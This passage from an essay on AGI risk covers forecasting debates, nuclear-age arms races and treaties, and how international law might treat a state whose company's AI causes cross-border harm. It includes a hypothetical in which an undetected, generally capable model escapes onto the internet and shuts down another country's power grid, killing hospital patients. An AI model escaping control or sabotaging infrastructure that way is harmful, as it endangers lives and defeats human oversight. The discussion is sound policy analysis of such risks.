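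His argument is reasonable in a race, where publishing a method may spread it, but it also means that competition makes a crossing harder for outsiders to recognise. A developer could know it had reached general capability while governments, rivals and the public did not, and safeguards that depended on those outsiders would not be ready.

### The gradualist objection

The discussion so far assumes that there is a threshold to cross. Gradualists object that general capability is a collection of many abilities that improve at different rates, so no single model will mark the arrival of AGI. On this view, people will have years to learn from weaker systems, and it is misleading to speak of an inadvertent crossing.

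The broadest measure of progress seems to support them. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into a Capabilities Index. The best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for Astra in September 2026, according to Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra*. Progress sped up in 2024 and has since stayed close to 15 points a year. Astra's leap on ARC-AGI-3 barely changed this trend.

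The smooth index and the abrupt puzzle scores are compatible, because an average of many abilities can rise smoothly even if each ability jumps. Suppose an index covers 20 skills, and each month models go from complete failure to complete success at one of them. The index rises by a steady 5 points a month, so developers can't use it to predict which month will bring the ability to break into a power company.

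Evidence from ordinary work gives gradualists a better argument. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares benchmark forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He finds that AI completes much shorter tasks in real research than the benchmarks suggest. The length of task that AI could complete at OpenAI with 80% reliability also grew far more slowly between June and October than forecast. He argues that benchmarks favour tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, whereas real work is messier.

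METR's November results support the same conclusion. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, Newsroom America reports. Reinforcement learning can improve a skill quickly when a computer can check the answer, but it is harder to apply to skills such as choosing a research direction. Systems with these weaknesses are unlikely to have become generally capable without anyone noticing.

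This seems hard to reconcile with research at Anthropic going almost twice as fast. But the two findings concern different companies, and Naam uses little data from Anthropic because it has published less. The 1.9 figure is also based on benchmark scores, so his criticism applies to it. A model could double the pace of progress on benchmarks while helping less with messy work. It could also speed up research greatly without being able to direct it, since people at Anthropic still control the process and use AI largely as an assistant.

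Forecasts of AGI differ by decades, partly because forecasters use different definitions:

| Source | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Jensen Huang, September 2026 | AGI has already arrived |
| Metaculus forecasters, July 2026 | August 2028 for "weakly general" AI, October 2032 for the first general AI system |
| 2,778 AI experts surveyed in 2023 | 50% chance by 2047 that AI outperforms people at nearly all tasks |
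| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | Median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for practised forecasters, if AGI arrives before 2100 |

The Forecasting Research Institute used a demanding definition that requires AI to outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. It has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. According to Naam's evidence, those benchmarks overstate what AI can do at work, so the median expert's forecast may need less correction than the results suggest.

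The gradualist objection weakens one version of the fear, in which a company trains a coding assistant and is surprised to find that it has built AGI. An unsought crossing is much more plausible for a single skill, as with hacking. But the objection doesn't make an unrecognised crossing less likely, and may make it more likely. If capability rises steadily past a poorly defined threshold, developers have no reason to stop and check on any particular day, and each new model looks only slightly different from one that everybody has already accepted.

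Gradual progress also helps developers prepare only if their preparations keep pace with it. When time horizons double every four months, they grow eightfold between a company's yearly safeguard reviews. METR took 11 weeks to assess Anthropic's research, and Anthropic finished training at least one more model in roughly that time.

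## Earlier arms races and the treaties that followed

Governments misjudged their rivals and their own inventions long before AI. The best-documented examples come from the nuclear age, when governments also signed treaties whose results researchers can compare.

### Racing against a bomb that Germany wasn't building

The Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs, grew out of the fear that Nazi Germany would build one first. Werner Heisenberg, a Nobel laureate in physics, was working for the German government. But according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*, the Germans had decided by the end of 1942 that a bomb was unlikely to succeed, and they never turned their research into a large industrial programme. The Allies didn't know this. Houghton, in a doctoral dissertation on American scientific intelligence, writes that the Americans believed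 the German project was significantly ahead of theirs.

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, ordered the Alsos Mission to follow the Allied armies and find out whether Germany had atomic weapons. In November 1944 the mission found documents in Strasbourg showing that it had none. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, who pointed out that this was eight months before the first American test. The Allies had spent nearly two years racing against Germany when it was no longer competing.

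Work on the bomb continued after the discovery. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project at the end of 1944 because Germany had given up on building a bomb, but almost all of his colleagues stayed. The war with Japan was still going on, and the government had already built most of the huge factories that made the bomb's fuel. Some officers were also thinking about the Soviet Union as the next rival. Shortly after the fighting in Germany ended, the Alsos team entered a town the night before Soviet troops were due to occupy it and removed a large stock of radium without telling the Soviets. A race can outlast the threat that started it, so proof that China isn't racing to AGI might slow American developers less than one would hope.

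The "missile gap" was a similar mistake. In the late 1950s, many American officials and politicians believed that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles. Satellite photographs led them to revise this view, and a September 1961 intelligence estimate put the number of Soviet launchers at 10 to 25. Despite the lower estimate, the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles during the 1960s.

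Governments sometimes underestimate their rivals too. After the war, the Soviet Union built its first atomic bomb almost four years earlier than American experts had expected, according to Houghton.

### Castle Bravo: experts misjudge their own device

On 1 March 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Planners expected a yield of about 6 megatons, equivalent to 6 million tons of TNT. The actual yield was 15 megatons, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014).

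A hydrogen bomb gets much of its energy from the fusion of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Bravo made its tritium during the explosion from a solid fuel called lithium deuteride. When a neutron hits a lithium-6 nucleus, the nucleus splits into helium and tritium. The tritium fuses with deuterium, releasing energy and a fast neutron that can hit another lithium nucleus.

Only 40% of Bravo's lithium was lithium-6. Nearly all the rest was lithium-7, which the designers expected to add little. But high-energy neutrons can make tritium from either isotope, as *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* (Bates and Chadwick, 2024) explains. Lithium-7 also releases another neutron when this happens, so it supplied both extra tritium and extra neutrons. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* attributes the miscalculation to the designers' failure to realise how much the fuel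 would contribute.

Fallout contaminated inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. In the terms used for AI, this was an unprepared crossing, because the designers wanted a hydrogen bomb and knew at once that they had one, but had planned for a much smaller explosion. They were also trying to predict a single number using well-tested physics. AI developers have no comparable theory for predicting what a larger model will be able to do.

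However, Bravo is famous because the experts were wrong. In 1942, the physicist Enrico Fermi started the first nuclear reactor in the middle of Chicago, after calculating that it was safe. *Weapons of Mass Disruption* (Chesterman, 2021) recounts that it ran for four minutes and produced less than a watt. Fermi was right, so few people cite the case as a warning. In Bravo's own test series, two devices exploded with more than twice their predicted yield and another fell far short, according to *Operation Castle* on the hobbyist site Sonicbomb. To find out how often experts misjudge a new technology, researchers would need a full list of predictions and results, including the uneventful ones.

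### Five attempts at control

Governments tried to limit nuclear weapons almost as soon as they existed, and later tried to limit other dangers in similar ways.

| Agreement | What it limited | How others could check | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan (proposed 1946) | All nuclear activity, from raw materials to power plants | An international body would have controlled everything itself | The Soviet Union rejected it and tested a bomb in 1949 |
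| Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963) | Nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water | Each state used its own instruments, without inspections | The superpowers tested underground instead; France and China stayed out and kept testing in the air for years |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | The spread of nuclear weapons beyond the five states that already had them | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear plants | Nine states now have the bomb, far fewer than could build one |
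| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Developing, making and storing biological weapons | No inspectorate | The Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme |
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | Making and using chemicals that destroy the ozone layer | Countries report their figures, and scientists measure the gases in the air | Countries phased out 98% of these chemicals |

The Baruch Plan placed the heaviest demands on the Soviet Union, which would have had to open its territory and give up its own programme while the United States kept its bombs until the new system was working. In 1953, President Eisenhower proposed a different bargain, called Atoms for Peace. Chesterman describes it as nearly the reverse of the Baruch Plan, because it would spread nuclear materials and expertise to any state that promised not to seek the bomb. The IAEA, founded four years later, was responsible for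 checking that states kept to peaceful uses.

*Lessons for COP30*, the Earth.Org article that gives the 98% figure, calls the Montreal Protocol a notable exception among environmental treaties. It helped that a few companies made most of the chemicals and could sell substitutes. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that didn't join, the kind of penalty that Barrett and Dannenberg recommend for climate treaties. Outside checks worked too. In 2018, scientists reported an unexplained rise in emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas. Researchers traced much of it to eastern China, and the emissions then fell.

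### Why states refuse to be watched

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states avoid arms control mainly because inspectors learn too much. A visit to confirm that a base has no banned missiles also shows the inspectors how to attack it. Fear of cheating is a more obvious reason, but they argue that it can't be the whole explanation, because a state can prove its honesty by letting inspectors in.

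Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that watches it. In each period, a secret attempt costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If it doesn't succeed, the other side notices it with probability τ. New weapons would improve the cheater's position by G, compared with being caught and punished. The deal saves the two sides S between them by avoiding an arms race or a war. Leaving aside the discount on future gains, the watched state will keep its word if

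[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

An arms deal can hold only if the chance that cheating ends it, multiplied by the most the other side could offer as a reward for compliance, is greater than what a state expects to gain by cheating. Detection therefore has to be better when weapons are quick to build or would greatly shift the balance of power.

A second condition, which protects the inspected state, is that inspections must not reveal so much that the other side would rather attack, or build more weapons of its own, than keep the deal. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. When inspections reveal a lot more, there may be no level of openness that satisfies both conditions.

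Coe and Vaynman test this against three very different rivalries:

- Iraq obstructed inspectors in the 1990s even though it had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996. It believed that the United States would use what they learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured anyone, which contributed to the war of 2003.
- Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might expose its military weaknesses, while France wouldn't accept limits without them. The most successful agreement covered only large warships, which spies could count.
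- During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that each could monitor from outside. They agreed to inspections only in the rare cases where these seemed to carry little risk.

These rivalries account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the problem arose in important cases, but it did not necessarily cause 40% of the failures. Coe and Vaynman also chose the cases themselves, and other historians put more weight on domestic politics.

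The theory fits the test ban well. An explosion in the air leaves radioactive debris that other countries can detect, so nobody needed inspectors. The superpowers left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on how many inspections to allow. As a result, the treaty reduced fallout but didn't stop either side from developing new warheads.

AI companies face a commercial version of this problem. An evaluator who can tell how capable an unreleased model is may also learn how the company built it. Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence for this reason.

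### Weapons that look like ordinary technology

Inspections are most intrusive when a weapon closely resembles something civilian. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examined 24 military technologies, some in more than one period, for a total of 29 episodes. They graded each on how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian uses, and on how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors need to see more when the uses are hard to distinguish, and they might discover more unrelated secrets when the technology is widely used.

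| Military and civilian uses | Range of uses | Episodes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Narrow | 2 | Agreements on both, including long-range missiles from the 1970s |
| Easy to distinguish | Wide | 16 | Many agreements, for example on warships and aircraft, with restricted inspections or none |
| Hard to distinguish | Narrow | 6 | Agreements on nuclear, chemical and early biological technology, but not on the other three |
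| Hard to distinguish | Wide | 5 | One flawed agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention |

Military and civilian uses of a technology can become easier or harder to tell apart over time. In 1964, the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles but also wanted to inspect Soviet space-launch sites, because the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch pads for missiles and space launches. The Soviets refused. By the early 1970s, they kept their missiles in underground silos that looked nothing like a space centre, and the Americans stopped asking for inspections. As satellites became more versatile, by contrast, repair craft became harder to tell from weapons, and three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed.

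Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology were hard to tell apart, because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. The Non-Proliferation Treaty would therefore have meant little without inspectors. But the technology had a narrow range of uses, so inspectors learned hardly anything about a country's tanks or aircraft. West German officials worried in 1967 that the Soviets would use inspections for industrial espionage. They also thought inspections would show Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb, which would give the Soviets less reason to attack.

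Iraq belonged to the treaty, yet it hid the extent of its nuclear programme from even this inspectorate until after the Gulf War of 1991. The treaty also had the backing of the superpowers. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that they used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance. The small number of nuclear states may owe as much to that shared interest as to the design of the treaty.

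Biological weapons are among the hardest to control by treaty because a vaccine laboratory needs much of the same equipment as a weapons laboratory. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme, partly behind a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and President Yeltsin admitted the truth only in 1992. Even so, in 2001 major powers blocked a plan to add verification to the convention (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026, *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*).

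Vaynman and Volpe group AI with biology because the signs of military use would be hidden in software and the technology is spreading widely. They suggest that states limit harmful behaviour instead of capabilities. A state could then respond only after the damage was done, which is a serious drawback if the danger is a single irreversible step.

Vaynman and Volpe's evidence about AI is indirect, however, because their study leaves out technologies that only support or improve weapons, which describes most military AI. They acknowledge that nobody has ever agreed to limit these technologies, but they think this is partly because states had little to gain. If AGI is as dangerous as some people fear, states would have a great deal to gain from limiting it. The worst category also contains only five episodes, and Vaynman and Volpe graded the technologies themselves.

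### Whether treaties change what states do

States do not always obey the treaties they sign. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) reviews 224 quantitative studies of treaties and combines the results of the 82 better ones. The studies covered treaties on trade and finance, the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea, and security. Only the trade and finance treaties consistently achieved their intended effects.

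In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers, Poirier and Hoffman report that enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the one design feature that seemed to help treaties outside trade and finance. Oversight, transparency and complaint procedures made no measurable difference.

This is consistent with Coe and Vaynman's model, even though they treat monitoring as essential. In the model, detection deters cheating only because the other side then withdraws the benefits of the deal, so monitoring without a penalty would also achieve nothing there. An AI agreement with excellent audits but no penalties for violations could fail for the same reason.

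Hoffman and colleagues included only treaties among more than two countries, so they left out the main nuclear agreements between Washington and Moscow, and their findings may not apply to a deal between the United States and China. A treaty that appears to have no effect may still have one that is hard to measure, particularly if its purpose is to prevent a rare disaster.

A treaty's effect is also hard to separate from the kind of state that joins it. A country that never wanted nuclear weapons loses nothing by promising not to build them, and its compliance then makes the treaty look successful. Political scientists have argued about how to correct for this. According to a summary in PoliSciData's *New View on Treaty Effects*, Simmons and Hopkins concluded in 2005 that treaties both select states that would have complied anyway and constrain members' behaviour afterwards.

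Two other teams used a database of 128 arms control agreements during a two-day research event in April 2026, so their results are preliminary. Wan and colleagues found that almost 40% of the agreements had no oversight. States made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

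In *Signed but Not Sealed*, Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues (2026) looked at why states sign agreements and then fail to ratify them. They found no significant link between ratification and a treaty's design. If anything, treaties with stricter verification had slightly better ratification, so negotiators may not need to weaken a treaty to keep its members. But they warn that an AI company might move to a country with looser rules, which an army can't do.

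### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI most resembles biology, where the same work can cure or kill and a dangerous project can look ordinary from outside. The early nuclear race is also a good comparison, because each side acted on guesses about a hidden programme. But everyone agreed on what an atomic bomb was, and a test left no doubt that someone had built one. Governments that wanted to ban AGI would first have to agree on what it is.

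The ozone case is probably the least similar to AI. Manufacturers could replace the harmful chemicals with others that worked just as well in refrigerators. A company can't easily replace general capability with something equally profitable, because the same abilities make AGI both valuable and dangerous. Foreign scientists could also measure the chemicals in the air, but they can't detect an AI model that way.

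In 1975, more than a hundred biologists met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety rules for gene-splicing, including a halt to the riskiest experiments. Chesterman notes that almost all of them worked at public institutions, and that most of the world's leading researchers could fit in one meeting. AI developers are private companies in at least two rival countries, so he doubts that a similar meeting would have the same authority today.

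All these cases are well known, which makes them a poor sample. People remember the Montreal Protocol because it worked and the Soviet biological programme because it was shocking. The database of 128 agreements has a different bias because it can't include deals that states never reached. Vaynman and Volpe reduce this bias by including every military technology that met their criteria, whether or not states agreed to limit it.

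The nuclear record is also biased, because no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. In *Why Arms Control?*, Wolfsthal (2020) says verified agreements arguably kept the arms race from getting worse, but he also credits "a good deal of luck". There has been only one Cold War, so historians can't tell how often the same rivalry and treaties would have ended in disaster.

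## What existing international law already requires

No treaty in force limits how capable an AI system may be. But states have duties to one another even without a special agreement, and some of these may already apply to AI.

International law has several sources. A treaty binds only the states that join it. Customary law forms when states generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires it, and it binds states whatever treaties they have signed. Foster, in *Stringent due diligence under customary international law*, points out that customary duties on climate change will bind the United States even after it leaves the Paris Agreement. General principles are ideas that most legal systems share, such as good faith. Declarations and codes of conduct, such as the G7's 2023 code for AI developers, aren't binding, though courts may consult them when deciding how a careful government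 would have behaved.

### A crossing in one country, harm in another

Suppose a private company in state A trains a model that reaches general capability, and the company's tests don't detect this. The company uses the model internally as a programming agent. The model gets onto the internet and shuts down part of the power grid in state B, and hospital patients there die as a result. Nobody in A's government knew what the model could do, but B wants to hold A responsible for the harm.

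B might first argue that the company's conduct counts as A's own. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the rules in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. A state is responsible for the conduct of its officials, of bodies that exercise governmental powers, and of anyone who acts on its instructions or under its control, and for conduct that it later adopts as its own. Courts apply the control test strictly. In 1986, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) held that the United States was not responsible for all the abuses of the Nicaraguan rebels it had financed, trained and equipped, because nobody had shown that it had effective control of the operations in which the abuses took place.

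Tax breaks, cheap electricity and speeches about winning the race would fall well short of this. The result would be different if A ran its own AGI programme, because the developers would then be officials or work on the government's instructions.

B can also argue that A failed to regulate the company, which doesn't require treating the company's acts as A's. The ICJ, the main court of the United Nations, held in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change that a state answers for its own failure to regulate companies under its jurisdiction. The problem there was similar, because private companies cause much of the world's pollution. A government therefore can't avoid responsibility by leaving AGI to private companies, but B would have to show that A's government was itself negligent.

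### From a smelter's fumes to the climate

Negligence matters only if A had a duty to be careful. The most promising candidate is the duty to prevent harm across borders, which courts developed in disputes about much simpler technology. Fumes from a private smelter in Trail, Canada, damaged crops and trees in Washington State. In 1941, a tribunal ruled that a country may not let its territory be used in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another country, provided that clear and convincing evidence establishes the injury. The tribunal awarded compensation and set rules for the smelter's future operation.

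The ICJ stated a broader duty in 1949, when it held that no state may knowingly let anyone use its territory to violate the rights of other states. Two British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters, and 44 sailors had died. The court concluded that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned the ships.

In 2010, the International Court of Justice ruled on a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills on a river they share. It described the duty to prevent environmental harm as one of due diligence. A state must use the means reasonably available to it, but it doesn't break the law merely because harm occurs.

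The 2025 opinion applies this duty to the climate and explains what it requires. A government must pass and enforce suitable laws, actively seek the scientific information it needs, assess the risks, and notify and consult other states where appropriate. The court expects more care as harm becomes more likely or more serious. It also recognises a duty to cooperate. Foster notes that states can meet this duty without concluding a treaty, but they must try in good faith to agree on some form of collective action.

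The opinion isn't binding but gives authoritative guidance, according to Simmons & Simmons' *The ICJ's Climate Change Advisory Opinion* (2025). Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict* adds that states owe the duty to the international community as a whole. If the same were true of AI, a state could complain about a dangerous project before suffering any harm itself. The court has not said so, since its opinion concerns only the environment.

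### Whether harm through software counts

The International Law Commission published separate articles in 2001 on preventing harm from hazardous activities. They suit AI well in some ways, because they cover both a low probability of disastrous harm and a high probability of lesser harm, and they require a state to authorise a hazardous activity in advance and assess its risks. But they apply only to harm that an activity causes "through its physical consequences".

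The Commission added this limit to exclude the effects of monetary and economic policy. According to its commentary, the harm must result from a physical quality of the activity. For example, the articles cover the risk that a weapons store might explode, but not the risk that someone might later use the weapons in a war.

The blackout in B resulted from what the model did with other people's computers, not from the AI data centre's physical qualities, such as its heat and huge demand for electricity. B could reply that electrical signals are physical, and that the deaths certainly were. This argument is reasonable but stretches the text, and it would be weaker still if the model had emptied bank accounts or manipulated an election. An AI-designed virus that leaked from a laboratory would fit the articles much better.

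B could also invoke the 1949 ruling, because it concerned mines and warships and has no physical test. However, the ruling refers to what a state knowingly allows, and A didn't know. Governments also disagree about how it applies to computers. In 2015, a group of United Nations experts recommended, as a voluntary norm, that states not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful acts online. France and the Netherlands consider this a legal duty, while the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel have questioned whether a binding rule exists.

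The American position matters most because so many frontier developers are in the United States. B would therefore have a serious argument that A owed it a duty, but could not rely on a settled rule.

### Whether A broke its duty

If a court accepted the duty, it would examine what A's government knew, what it could have found out, and what it did. If A had required independent tests, inspected the company and still missed the ability, it would probably have met its duty, and B would have to bear its own losses. B's case would be much stronger if A had no inspectors, no reporting rules and no power to stop a dangerous project.

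B would also have a stronger case if A had known about the crossing but been unprepared for it. If the company had told A's government that its model was generally capable, and the government had let it continue with weak safeguards, A could not plead ignorance.

Ignorance is only a partial defence, because a state must look for the information it needs. Since the attack on Hugging Face and the other incidents of 2026, a government could hardly claim that nobody foresaw an AI agent breaking into other people's systems. It could more plausibly claim that nobody foresaw general capability in a particular model.

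A court might still ask less of A than the ICJ asks of states on climate change. The ICJ called that standard "stringent" because scientists agree that greenhouse gases are already causing significant harm. AI researchers don't agree on whether loss of control is likely.

A might argue that stricter rules would have let a rival win the race. Foster counts seven elements of due diligence, including a state's resources, the available science and the precautionary principle, but fear of falling behind isn't among them. A would have to persuade the court that accepting the danger for the sake of its security was reasonable. It would have firmer grounds for withholding some information, because the Commission's articles on prevention let a state withhold data vital to national security or to protecting industrial secrets. The state must still cooperate in good faith and share as much as it can.

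Failing to consult other states may be easier to prove than failing to regulate. In the pulp mills case, the court found that Uruguay had failed to inform Argentina properly, but rejected the claim that the mill had unlawfully polluted the river. It ordered no compensation because it considered a formal finding of the breach sufficient. B might win a similar judgment if A had never assessed the risks to other countries or told them about the project.

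### Causation and remedies

To obtain compensation, B would have to show that the model caused the blackout and that A's negligence caused the model's escape. The company holds most of the evidence for the first point, but a court can make allowances for this. In 1949, the ICJ relied on indirect evidence against Albania because a state with exclusive control of its territory can keep better evidence from the victim.

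The second point is harder. In 2007, the ICJ found that Serbia had failed in its duty to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica. It ordered no compensation, because nobody had shown with enough certainty that Serbia could have averted the genocide by trying. A could raise a similar defence if the best available tests would also have missed the model's ability.

The model might also have copied itself to servers in several countries, or spies from a third state might have stolen it before it escaped. Either event would complicate B's case but not end it. According to the climate opinion, courts can divide responsibility among several states that contributed to the same injury.

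If B proved its case, A would have to stop the breach and repair the damage, usually by paying compensation. A court might also order something like the operating rules for the Trail smelter. If the company was still training models, such rules would probably be more useful to B than money.

B may struggle to get A into court. The ICJ can decide a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and neither the United States nor China has accepted it in general. A judgment doesn't guarantee payment either. The court ordered Albania to pay compensation in 1949, and Albania didn't settle the claim until 1992. B's citizens might have a better chance suing the company in an ordinary court.

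All of these remedies come after the harm, and none would be useful after human extinction. For the worst risks, the law can only help by changing what governments do beforehand.

### Precaution and the right to life

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges states to guard against catastrophic risk from AI. They begin with the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty doesn't excuse delay in preventing grave or irreversible harm. The best-known version, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, concerns the environment, but governments have since applied the principle to food safety, chemicals and biotechnology. Druzin and colleagues conclude that it has become a general principle of international law and covers AI, where scientists disagree about whether the danger exists.

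Druzin and colleagues connect precaution with due diligence. In 2011, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised that states must take precautions over deep-sea mining when there are "plausible indications of potential risks", even if the evidence is insufficient. Many experts have warned of extinction from AI, so Druzin and colleagues think a government that ignored the possibility would fail this test.

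Under international human rights law, the right to life forbids governments to kill people arbitrarily and obliges them to protect people from other threats. Companies have no direct duties under this law, but a state must regulate them. The European Court of Human Rights has applied the duty to protect life to natural disasters, so the threat needn't come from a person, and Druzin and colleagues see no reason to treat an uncontrolled AI differently. The duty can also extend to people abroad if activities in the state's territory endanger them.

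On this view, governments must assess the risks of advanced AI, license and supervise dangerous development, investigate failures and cooperate with other states. Druzin and colleagues leave the details of regulation to later work, but suggest requiring developers to prove a system safe before selling it. They concede that reversing the usual burden of proof in this way has too little international support so far. The ICJ declined to reverse it in the pulp mills case.

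### Does the precautionary argument hold?

Lawyers still disagree about the precautionary principle's status. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2006 World Trade Organization (WTO) panel, which noted that no international court had recognised precaution as a general rule of law. They also cite the legal scholar Arie Trouwborst, who thought in 2007 that the principle covered only the environment. The ICJ's 2025 climate opinion strengthens the principle's standing by treating precaution as part of due diligence, but it does so in an environmental case. Martin and Kelly cite the opinion and consider the principle "surely applicable" to AGI, but they don't explain how it extends from the environment to AGI.

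Druzin and colleagues could answer that precaution needn't be a separate rule. If states must take due care to protect life, precaution may describe what due care means when the evidence is incomplete. This is probably the best version of their argument, since the right to life isn't limited to environmental harm.

The argument that human rights law already requires states to guard against extinction from AI must also address foreseeability. When someone complains that the police failed to protect a particular person, the European Court of Human Rights asks whether the authorities knew, or should have known, of a "real and immediate risk". The risk of extinction from AI may be real, but few people would call it immediate. Druzin and colleagues reply that judges use a broader test for dangers to the public. They cite the United Nations Human Rights Committee, which requires protection from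 "reasonably foreseeable" threats and has considered harm from rising seas 10 to 15 years ahead.

The outcome of that case weakens the reply. The islanders who brought it against Australia won on their rights to home, family life and culture, but the Committee did not find a violation of their right to life because it thought Australia still had time to protect them. A court could likewise find that states still have time to protect people from AGI, particularly if it accepted forecasts that put AGI in the 2040s.

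The European cases about dangerous activities also involved well-understood hazards. In the leading case, a methane explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul killed 39 people in 1993, two years after experts had warned the authorities of the danger. Nobody can describe the path from a frontier model to human extinction so precisely. AI-assisted hacking is much more like the Istanbul case, because developers have measured models' ability to help with hacking and seen its effects.

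Critics of the precautionary principle object that it counts a technology's risks and ignores its benefits. Druzin and colleagues respond that Cass Sunstein, its most influential critic, accepts the principle for possible catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. This response addresses the fear of losing AI's economic benefits, but not a government's fear that a rival's superintelligence would itself be a catastrophe. A government with that fear could cite the principle as a reason to race, and the principle alone doesn't establish which catastrophe to guard against first.

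Enforcement is the weakest part of the argument, although Druzin and colleagues chose human rights law partly because it has working courts. They compare AI with climate change, where campaigners have won cases against governments. The European Court of Human Rights could hear a complaint against Britain or France, but most frontier developers are in the United States and China. The United States has ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, but not the protocol that lets individuals complain to the UN Human Rights Committee. China signed the covenant in 1998 but has never ratified it. The right to life also binds both countries as customary law, but their citizens have no international court in which to enforce it.

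The principle may help states that want to act, even if it doesn't oblige them to. Trade agreements limit how a country can restrict imports, so a government that restricted a foreign AI model might have to defend its decision. WTO judges have accepted that a government protecting health may rely on a respected minority of scientists. Druzin and colleagues think the same reasoning would protect AI safety rules.

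There is a persuasive case that existing international law gives governments a modest duty to study the danger of AGI research, supervise developers and cooperate with each other. A duty to stop the research would be much harder to derive, and no court has yet ruled on either duty.

### The treaty that already exists

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty, called the Framework Convention, requires parties to ensure their use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must assess and reduce risks, offer remedies to people whose rights AI systems violate, and consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. The convention doesn't mention AGI or loss of control.

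Several exceptions would matter for states A and B. The convention does not cover national defence at all. A member need not apply it to activities that protect national security, although those activities must still respect human rights law. Research on systems that are not yet available for use is also exempt, unless testing could interfere with people's rights. A developer could argue that an unreleased model is still research, even if its own staff use it every day. B would answer that a model able to reach the internet could interfere with people's rights as soon as it started running.

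The rules for companies are flexible too. Each member chooses whether to apply the convention's principles directly to private developers or to address the risks by other suitable means. Norway chose direct application and Ukraine chose other measures, according to the declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the exemption of most private-sector activity to limit the convention's effect.

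The Council of Europe's AI convention is not yet in force. By late October 2026 it had 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, but not China. Only the European Union had ratified it, in May 2026. To take effect, it needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and the European Union is not a member state. Even if four more states had ratified it by mid-December 2026, it would not take effect until April 2027.

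*Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, gives two reasons for the delay. Ratification can require a parliamentary vote and new national laws, whereas a minister can sign in an afternoon. Governments may also be wary of the conference of members, which would interpret the convention and monitor how they applied it once it took effect. In the meantime, countries that have signed must not defeat the convention's purpose, but they can end this duty by announcing that they no longer intend to join.

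The European Union's AI Act is stronger, but it is regional law. It requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models sold in the Union to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Union will use the Act to apply the convention to private companies. An American developer that wants European customers has to comply, but the Act gives the Union no power over a model that never enters its market. It is unsettled how far the Act covers a model that a company uses only internally.

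### Sabotage as self-help

A state that can't get a remedy in court might act on its own. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes that states deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening sabotage. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argue that a rival's superintelligence would endanger a state whether or not the rival kept control of it, so no great power would simply wait for it to be built.

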